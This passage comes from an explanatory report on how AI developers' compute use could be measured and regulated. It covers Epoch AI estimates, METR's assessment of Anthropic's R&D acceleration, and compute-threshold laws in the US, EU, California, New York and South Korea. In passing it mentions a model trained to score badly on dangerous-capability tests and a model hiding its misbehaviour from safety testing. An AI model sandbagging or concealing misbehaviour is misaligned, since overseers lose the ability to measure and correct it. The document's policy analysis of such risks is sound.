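Other companies used the rest to run openly available language models, rank advertisements, generate images, and work on biology and robotics, among other things. A system that tracked only the five largest developers could therefore miss more than half of the world's AI compute, though it would cover most of the companies training the most capable models.

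### Research and customers

There is only rough information on how leading AI companies split their compute between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024.

Research and experiments made up most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If R&D took more than half of the company's total compute, research and experiments took more than a quarter. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, so research and experiments probably cost at least $1.7 billion. At other labs too, they use more compute than final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

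Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, and the rest on serving customers, some of them through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates how much compute went to sales through these three companies, starting from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid them as their share of revenue. If that share was 20 to 40% of what customers paid, the sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models. Since less than half of Anthropic's compute served customers, Epoch AI puts the compute behind these sales at roughly 10% of the company's total.

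R&D compute can grow substantially even as its share of total compute falls. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to R&D in 2025 than in 2024, but its total compute more than quadrupled over the year. Half of its capacity at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice its entire capacity a year earlier.

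## What can compute records reveal about capability and risk?

Suppose an auditor had good records of how many chips a leading developer has, which ones it has reserved and what it uses them for. The auditor might try to work out how large a model the company could train, whether a new model is on the way, how much of its research is done by AI, and how much effort it puts into safety. The records would help with all of these, but each inference could be wrong.

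### From total capacity to the largest training run

A developer's capacity limits the size of its training runs. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had used all of it for one training run of 100 days, in a 16-bit format and at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

(1.7 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP

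That is about 145 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI would not do this, because it would have to switch off ChatGPT for three months. It also rents its chips in many data centres, and linking them all for one job would be very hard. If final training runs get less than a quarter of the company's compute, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 suggest, they would share less than 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP over the same 100 days. But a run could last longer than 100 days, or use an 8-bit format and go up to twice as fast. The limit could easily be several times too high or too low.

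Computing capacity is better evidence of what a developer can't do than of what it can. A company with 1,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, so it would need about eight years to reach 10^26. This conclusion fails if the company also rents chips the auditor doesn't know about, or starts from an open model somebody else trained.

Even an accurate figure for training compute is an uncertain guide to what a model can do. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that such estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor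 of ten.

### From a reserved block to a new model

Computing capacity can be reserved months before a training run, so reservations can give a warning that records of past use come too late to provide. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training a language model, takes months of planning and dedicated hardware. A plan that sets aside 100,000 H100s for 90 days would allow a run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. An auditor who saw the plan could ask about the model before it was trained.

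But the company might be reserving the chips for a product launch, for generating training data or for hundreds of small experiments. It might also abandon the run. The auditor would have to find out whether the chips ended up working on one job, and could later check this in the scheduler's log.

A finished training run doesn't necessarily lead to a release. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic completed training runs for three models that were still unreleased in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders learnt of them from a report by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do. A regulator with records of large training jobs could have known about them earlier, which matters because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

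Someone relying on compute records can also miss models, because a developer can improve an existing model with further training, or train a small model on a larger one's answers, without using a large block of chips.

### From internal inference to automated research

If AI agents do more of a company's research, the company will probably spend more compute on running them. This is the idea behind Metric 12 of the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 for tracking the automation of AI R&D. Companies would report how many operations they used for each of seven activities:

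- pre-training
- mid-training, which continues training on more selective data
- post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour and skills
- evaluation
- experimentation
- internal inference, such as coding and research agents
- external deployment, meaning use by customers.

Chan and colleagues would look for a company shifting its compute towards internal inference, especially relative to external deployment. If internal inference had grown much faster, the company's own staff would be relying more on AI. Equal growth in both might only mean that the company had grown.

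Shares alone would not be enough. In this invented example, the company's total compute doubles:

| Use | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference | 5 units (5%) | 30 units (15%) | 6 times |
| External deployment | 50 units (50%) | 80 units (40%) | 1.6 times |
| Training, evaluation and experiments | 45 units (45%) | 90 units (45%) | 2 times |
| Total | 100 units | 200 units | 2 times |

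Internal inference grew sixfold, but its percentage only tripled, so a reader who saw only the percentages would underestimate its growth. The same reader might think that training and experiments had not grown at all. Metric 12 avoids this problem because it is reported in operations, but the problem would return if a company published only the percentages.

Sixfold growth in compute doesn't mean six times as much research. If the company had also halved the compute needed to generate text, its agents would produce twelve times as much text. They might also produce a lot of code that nobody needs. The split between internal and external use also depends on customer demand, since a company short of customers has spare chips for its staff. Companies may also define the categories differently. One company could count the compute used to generate training text for its next model as internal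 inference, while another could count it as post-training.

An AI company can run many agents at once without fully automating its research and development. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* But the company also said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the R&D it measured.

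Chan and colleagues warn that the relation between such measures and the pace of progress may be far from linear. AI could do almost all of the work while progress still depends on how quickly people choose the research direction. The measures would then indicate a high degree of automation, even though progress had not accelerated much. If AI later took over choosing the direction too, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures hardly changed.

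#### Why Chan and colleagues think it feasible, but want it confidential

The paper rates the feasibility of Metric 12 as moderate to high, because leading companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure. The main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories. The paper suggests using one automatic classifier to label the jobs on a cluster and another to label the internal logs of agents and chats. Outsiders can estimate some of the split between uses from spending, but not in much detail.

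The rating seems reasonable for the raw quantities, because Anthropic gave METR figures for training compute in many areas and for its spending on AI agents over time. It is less certain that a classifier could identify a job's purpose, since that information is often missing from the logs.

Chan and colleagues consider the information highly sensitive. Competitors could learn from it how much compute a company has and how productively its researchers use it, and many leading companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Confidential figures would also need checking, because a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

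Industry totals would protect companies, but they could hide the most important information, such as a large change at one company. Suppose that five companies of equal size each use 5% of their compute for internal inference, and one of them raises its share to 50%. The industry's share rises to 14%, the same as if all five had nearly tripled theirs. Whoever collects the reports would have to look at each company's figures separately, even if the public sees only the total.

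Metric 13 is easier to calculate and somewhat less sensitive. It is a company's spending on R&D compute divided by its total R&D spending, including salaries. A rise could mean that AI is replacing human work, but it could also result from larger training runs or more expensive chips. Chan and colleagues suggest reading it together with Metric 12, which could separate inference spending from training spending.

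### From the safety share to safety effort

The share of R&D compute a company uses for safety work, such as Anthropic's 6% overall or 12% within AI-driven R&D, is an ambiguous measure of its safety effort. If a company's R&D compute triples while the safety share drops from 6% to 4%, its safety researchers have twice as much compute as before, and everyone else in R&D has slightly more than three times as much. Whether safety effort has gone up or down depends on whether safety research has to keep pace with the development of more capable models. Most people who worry about advanced AI think it does, in which case the lower share is bad news.

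Metric 12 doesn't include a category for safety. To compare safety research with capabilities research, Chan and colleagues prefer to test how well AI performs research tasks in each field and to survey staff on how much AI speeds up their work. They would also count researchers by team. These measures have problems too, such as the subjectivity of surveys, but they are closer to what people want to know.

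More compute may help safety research less than it helps other research. Chan and colleagues note that safety research could be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, for instance if a model hides its misbehaviour. A company could then run ten times as many automated tests, and so raise the share of its compute spent on safety, without getting much better at detecting such misbehaviour.

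### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In spring 2026, Anthropic's models seemed to be improving faster than before. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible reasons. The change could be noise, or Anthropic could be catching up after lagging behind. AI might have made its researchers much more productive, though Todd doubted this. Or Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. The evidence for this was that its new model, Mythos, cost about five times more, which suggested it was about five times larger.

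METR could check the training-compute explanation because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 staff members. thezvi quotes METR's main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

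METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The most precise evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

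Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to the use of AI. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their research and did little of it on its own.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns that the index might overstate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees who used the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly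 because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said that they might give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This supports Chan and colleagues' view of how sensitive such data are, since even a company that invited outsiders to examine its records would not let them publish everything they used. As a result, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

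Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration that depends partly on what caused it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and the change must plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

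### Tadepalli's reply: count the compute behind the experiments

Training compute is only part of R&D compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that even if METR is right that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, growth in compute for experiments could have caused some of it. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in compute for experiments, the share of the acceleration due to AI falls from METR's 80% to less than 50%.

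He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to interpret claims that AI multiplies labour. If AI makes labour four times as productive, then having it is as valuable to the company as having employees who, without AI, did four hours' work in every hour, whether they were coding, thinking or sitting in meetings, so writing code four times as fast isn't enough.

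Suppose that labour doubles and R&D compute triples:

2^0.55 × 3^0.45 ≈ 1.46 × 1.64 ≈ 2.4

Progress becomes 2.4 times as fast. In the formula, labour alone would have raised the pace by 46% and compute alone by 64%. Someone who knew only that labour had doubled might wrongly credit AI with the whole increase.

Because the two effects multiply, the share credited to each depends on the method of calculation. Comparing their logarithms gives labour 44% and compute 56%. If only labour had grown, the pace would have risen by 0.46 instead of 1.4, which is 33% of the increase. Without the extra labour, the pace would fall from 2.4 to 1.64, a loss of 54% of the increase. A report that gives a single percentage "due to AI" should specify how it was calculated.

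Tadepalli assumes that a company would expand R&D compute in proportion to the gain from AI. This follows from the formula if each extra chip costs the same, because doubling labour then makes it worthwhile to double compute too. Progress then doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase. If the same split applies to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 55% of it, or 44%.

The weakness of this argument is that it relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. If chips are scarce, using more for research leaves fewer for customers, so the company would expand R&D compute by less than the formula suggests. But for labour to get 80% of the credit, R&D compute could have grown by only about 24% while labour doubled. Such a small increase seems unlikely, because Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic's total compute grew almost sixfold during 2025, although most of that growth came before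 the period that METR studied.

The exponents are also uncertain. If they were 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for compute, the same doubling and tripling would give labour 65% of the credit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that compute for experiments is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the model. Tadepalli says that his main result doesn't depend on the exact formula, but the size of AI's share does.

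Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is also a cause of the extra compute, and METR's 80% could be right about what would have happened without AI. Tadepalli's figure is more useful for deciding what a rule could change. He thinks his result favours regulations that restrict R&D compute, since the acceleration would have been smaller without that compute. In his formula, halving R&D compute would slow progress by about 27% if labour stayed the same.

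A monthly series of Anthropic's R&D compute that listed experiments separately from large training runs would settle much of this. It would replace Tadepalli's assumption about compute growth with data, but it would not replace his exponents.

### How much compute does an innovation need?

If experiments need a lot of compute, records of R&D compute are a useful guide to future progress, and limiting that compute would slow developers down. Barnett found reasons to doubt this in a study of 36 pre-training innovations. For each, he added up the operations used in all the experiments in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of them would have been possible under various compute caps.

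A compute cap as low as the amount used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100 GPUs, would still have allowed about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He concludes the same about US export controls, because rival countries probably have enough chips for this kind of research.

A cap on operations and a cap on hardware affect different work. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s but only a negligible number of operations, because its developers didn't have to train whole models to test it. A quarter of the 36 innovations were like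 ZeRO in this respect. A cap on operations would not have affected them, and they would hardly have shown up in a compute record that counted only operations.

Innovations require increasing amounts of compute and hardware. If the trend continues until 2028, the median innovation that needs more than negligible compute will take 10^24 operations, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train leading models in 2025.

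The study probably understates how much compute the research used. It leaves out failed experiments, larger tests that other teams ran later, and everything that companies kept secret. It also leaves out post-training, including the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that teaches models to reason. But the figures don't show the minimum compute the research needed, because researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

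A more basic problem is that the study gives all 36 innovations the same weight. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a handful of changes that help more as training gets larger. Chan and colleagues cite an example in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Researchers under a tight compute cap might have found the transformer but underestimated how good it was. A company also works on many ideas at once, so a cap high enough to test any one of them could still stop it from testing them all.

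Barnett and Tadepalli therefore disagree less than they seem to. A cap tight enough to block most small experiments would have to apply to a few dozen chips, which almost any university has. A cap that affected only the largest companies would leave small experiments alone but could slow the testing of which results hold up at scale. Nobody has measured how much recent progress depends on that testing, and the answer matters a lot for any proposal to slow AI with a cap.

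### More computation after training

Training compute also became a weaker measure of capability when developers found that a model could do better on hard problems by using more compute after training. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known model to rely heavily on long reasoning.

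A model that uses 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^14 operations to generate a 1,000-token answer, at 2 operations per parameter per token. Making 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take 2 × 10^18 operations, or 10,000 times as many. The model's training compute would be the same in both cases, so a law with a training-compute threshold would treat both cases the same way.

This widens the gap between what customers can do with a model and what its developer can do. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, put the difference at "like 10,000x more compute" in the companies' favour. His figure was a loose remark rather than a measurement, but developers plausibly do have an advantage, because few customers would pay for so many attempts at one problem.

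Training compute still matters. Making a hundred attempts doesn't help much if the model never gets the answer right, or if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Extra attempts therefore help most in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. Reinforcement learning makes models better at using long reasoning, and the compute used for this learning belongs in the training total.

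But the training total doesn't show how many copies of a model are running. Suppose a company moves 100,000 H100s from serving customers to running its own research agents. At 10% utilisation in a 16-bit format, the chips could generate about 50 million tokens per second with the model above, enough for roughly a million agents at 50 tokens per second each. The real number could be several times lower, because agents often work with long texts, which take more computation and memory. Still, the company could greatly expand its automated research without training anything new, so its reported training compute would not change. A record of how it divided its chips would show the move in the first month.

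## Which laws make AI developers report compute?

In December 2026, a developer that moved 100,000 chips from serving customers to running its own research agents would probably not have to tell any government. Most AI laws that mention compute use it only to define which developers have duties, by setting a threshold number of operations. A developer has to calculate its training compute to find out whether such a law applies, but it doesn't have to report the result. The EU's AI Act is the main exception. The United States nearly had a reporting system, under an executive order that President Trump revoked on the day he returned to office.

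### The US order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) describes the order as the first compute threshold in use.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-teaming. Until Commerce chose a better definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The general threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no known model had reached it.

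Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines stood in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format, and a cluster of 60,000 H100s would exceed the threshold at its 8-bit peak but not at its 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

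The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed rule on 11 September 2024. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS about any training run or new cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected no more than about 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a wilful refusal to provide information can lead to a year in prison or a fine of $10,000. The fine is probably too small to deter a company with a cluster of this size, but the prison term might.

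Commerce had already used the same Act to demand information from some developers in early 2024. But Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished its rule, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory.

### Objections to the Commerce rule

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government understand the industry's strengths and weaknesses, but objected to using compute to decide who reports. It argued that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little threat, while a better model trained with less could be far more dangerous. It wanted the government to set thresholds based on performance instead and update them as AI improved. It noted that the government's AI Safety Institute had recently recommended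 judging models by their capabilities.

Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons why capability tests can't simply replace compute in deciding which models a law covers. Developers can measure a model's capabilities reliably only after training it, so they wouldn't know in advance whether the law applied to them. There is no standard set of tests, and two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions. A developer could also train a model to score badly on a test of dangerous skills. Pistillo and colleagues see compute as a way to choose which models to examine, and capability tests as a way to examine them.

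This is a good answer to the centre's objection, because BIS wanted to hear about training runs up to six months ahead, before there was a model to test. BIS would also have received red-teaming results, which are evidence about capabilities, from every developer above the threshold. The objection still applies to dangerous models below the threshold, which the rule would have missed.

The centre also argued that the rule would burden open-source projects. Volunteers in several countries may contribute to a model that nobody clearly owns, and they may have no one to track who holds copies or how well those copies are protected. This argument would be stronger if the threshold were lower. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. An informal group of volunteers is very unlikely to spend that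 much. Open models above the threshold would come from large companies, for which reporting would be a small burden. Even for them, though, asking who possesses a model makes little sense once anyone can download it.

Other critics, many of them Republicans, disputed the government's legal authority for the order. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that presidents could direct industry for national defence. The critics argued that Congress never meant it for supervising a mostly civilian technology in peacetime. But the Act also lets the government collect information about industries that matter for defence, and BIS has long used that power for industrial surveys. That power more clearly justifies asking companies how many chips they have than permanently requiring them to report safety tests. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the question.

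### The EU requires the figure

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't have such capabilities. The European Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if it seems just as capable.

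The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will pass them. The notification must include enough information to show this, which in practice means an estimate of training compute. According to the Act, developers can estimate this early because they have to set aside chips before a large run. For example, a company that reserves 100,000 H100s for three months to train one model should know before it starts that the run will far exceed the threshold.

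Developers of smaller general-purpose models have a separate duty to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The public doesn't see the compute figure, but the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

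These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies if a company gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

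A company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it makes a large change. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Few companies will use that much compute to adapt a model, so most will not have to report any.

The Act's figures cover individual models, and developers provide them when they train a model or when an authority asks, not monthly or quarterly. The figures also leave out most failed experiments and all the compute used to serve customers. The duties probably don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. If so, the Commission might not hear about unreleased models like the three that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026.

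### Laws that use compute only to decide who is covered

Laws in California, New York and South Korea use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it have to report on safety, but they don't have to report the compute itself.

| Law | What developers must report | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public report with each new model, and serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
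| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The results of risk assessments and safety measures, to the science ministry | 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for ignoring an order to comply | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |

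Illinois lawmakers passed a similar law, SB 315, in spring 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three state laws that requires third-party audits. SB 315 has probably not taken effect yet, because Illinois laws passed in spring normally start on the following 1 January.

A developer's estimate of its compute can decide whether these laws apply to it, since a small change in the assumed hardware utilisation can move a model across a compute threshold. The EU can ask to see the calculation, but California's attorney general would first need a reason to suspect an error.

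The laws also differ in which compute they count. SB 53 includes the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention compute used to generate training text beforehand. The EU includes that compute if the text is private. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^25 to generate private text would have a total of 1.2 × 10^26 under the EU's rules but could report being below California's threshold. Pistillo and colleagues expect some companies to find "creative ways" to stay below a threshold, including splitting up the work or outsourcing it. They mention a proposal to catch this by monitoring some compute use below the threshold, which none of the laws in the table does.

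### Are compute thresholds a good idea?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations but mainly requires companies to publish and report information.

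Good evidence supports Newsom's worry about small models. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. When researchers reversed its usual goal so that it searched for poisons, it proposed tens of thousands within six hours, including some known chemical weapons. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, also needed far less training compute than a large language model. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models to address this problem. But it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and some dangerous models may need so little compute that no threshold would be practical.

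Pistillo and colleagues still favour thresholds for large general-purpose models. More compute generally makes these models more capable, and developers can't use much less without making the model worse. Developers can estimate compute before training, and a regulator can later check the estimate against the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bill. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. A lower threshold would create much more work for everyone. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote.

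Choosing the right compute threshold is difficult because capabilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 were almost useless at arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps mostly result from how people score the tests. A model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit answer right scores zero on a strict test, even though it has almost learnt to do the sum. But a model that gives wrong answers isn't much use, so a sudden rise in right answers can matter in practice even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

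Work done after the main training run can also make a model much better. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. At the low end of that range, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. Regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold below the level that worries them. They might also want a lower threshold for open models, because other people can keep improving these models and the developer can't withdraw them once they are released.

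A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite a rate of improvement equal to doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate has held, a model trained now with less compute than even the EU's threshold could be as capable as one trained at the threshold of Biden's order in 2023. Some researchers have proposed thresholds in "effective compute", which would adjust for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation. But there is no agreed way to calculate it, and the result depends on which performance tests are used.

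Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem by bringing more small companies above a fixed threshold. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, raised this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill from Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill's 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That much compute costs about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

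A financial test would answer most of Sacks' objection. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft keeps that condition, a start-up with one $14 million model would be exempt. The drawback is that a small company with a very capable model would be exempt too.

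On balance, thresholds seem useful for deciding which large models deserve a closer look. I don't expect any single number to stay right for more than a few years, so the power to change it matters as much as the initial number.

### What the federal bills would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal bill whose text is public. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies:

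| Group | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, registration and yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

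The bill requires the public report to include details such as the release date, intended uses and risk assessments, but not compute. Large developers would also register with a new official in the Commerce Department, giving only their names, addresses, main owners and contact details. Every three months, they would normally send the official a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally, but the summary wouldn't have to include compute either. Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and failing to register could cost $10,000 a day.

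Auditors and assessors might still see compute records, because the bill gives them access to any records they reasonably need for their work. An assessor who wanted to know how heavily a company relied on its own AI agents could ask for the logs. But the bill doesn't require the assessor to ask for them or to report a compute figure to the government.

The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations if cheaper chips brought too many small companies under the law, but it could not lower it. If better algorithms produced dangerous models below that threshold, Congress would have to amend the law. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

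The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the original bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The report doesn't mention compute, though it would be an obvious thing to include in such a disclosure.

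Two stronger bills appeared around the same time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They consider the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, the strongest of the current bills. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, limit how quickly a company's models improve or how much of the inputs to AI development it uses. Compute is one of the main inputs, and CAISI would need reliable figures on a company's compute use to enforce a limit on it. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

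Other bills use compute mainly to define which systems they cover:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine at $1 million a day.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was ready to review it. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply above 10^25 operations, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is already well above that threshold.

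The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Developers that agree to government testing before they release a model would have to provide more information, including estimates of unsupervised use, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*. They could give those estimates in compute, hours or numbers of tasks. The bill changes the terms of testing agreements, so a company that didn't sign one wouldn't have to report anything.

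None of these bills is law. Any that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

### Does any law ask how a company divides its compute?

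None of the laws described here requires a company to report how much of its compute goes to training, experiments, customers and its own AI agents. The EU collects figures on the compute used to train individual models, and Biden's order would have collected figures on the capacity of large clusters.

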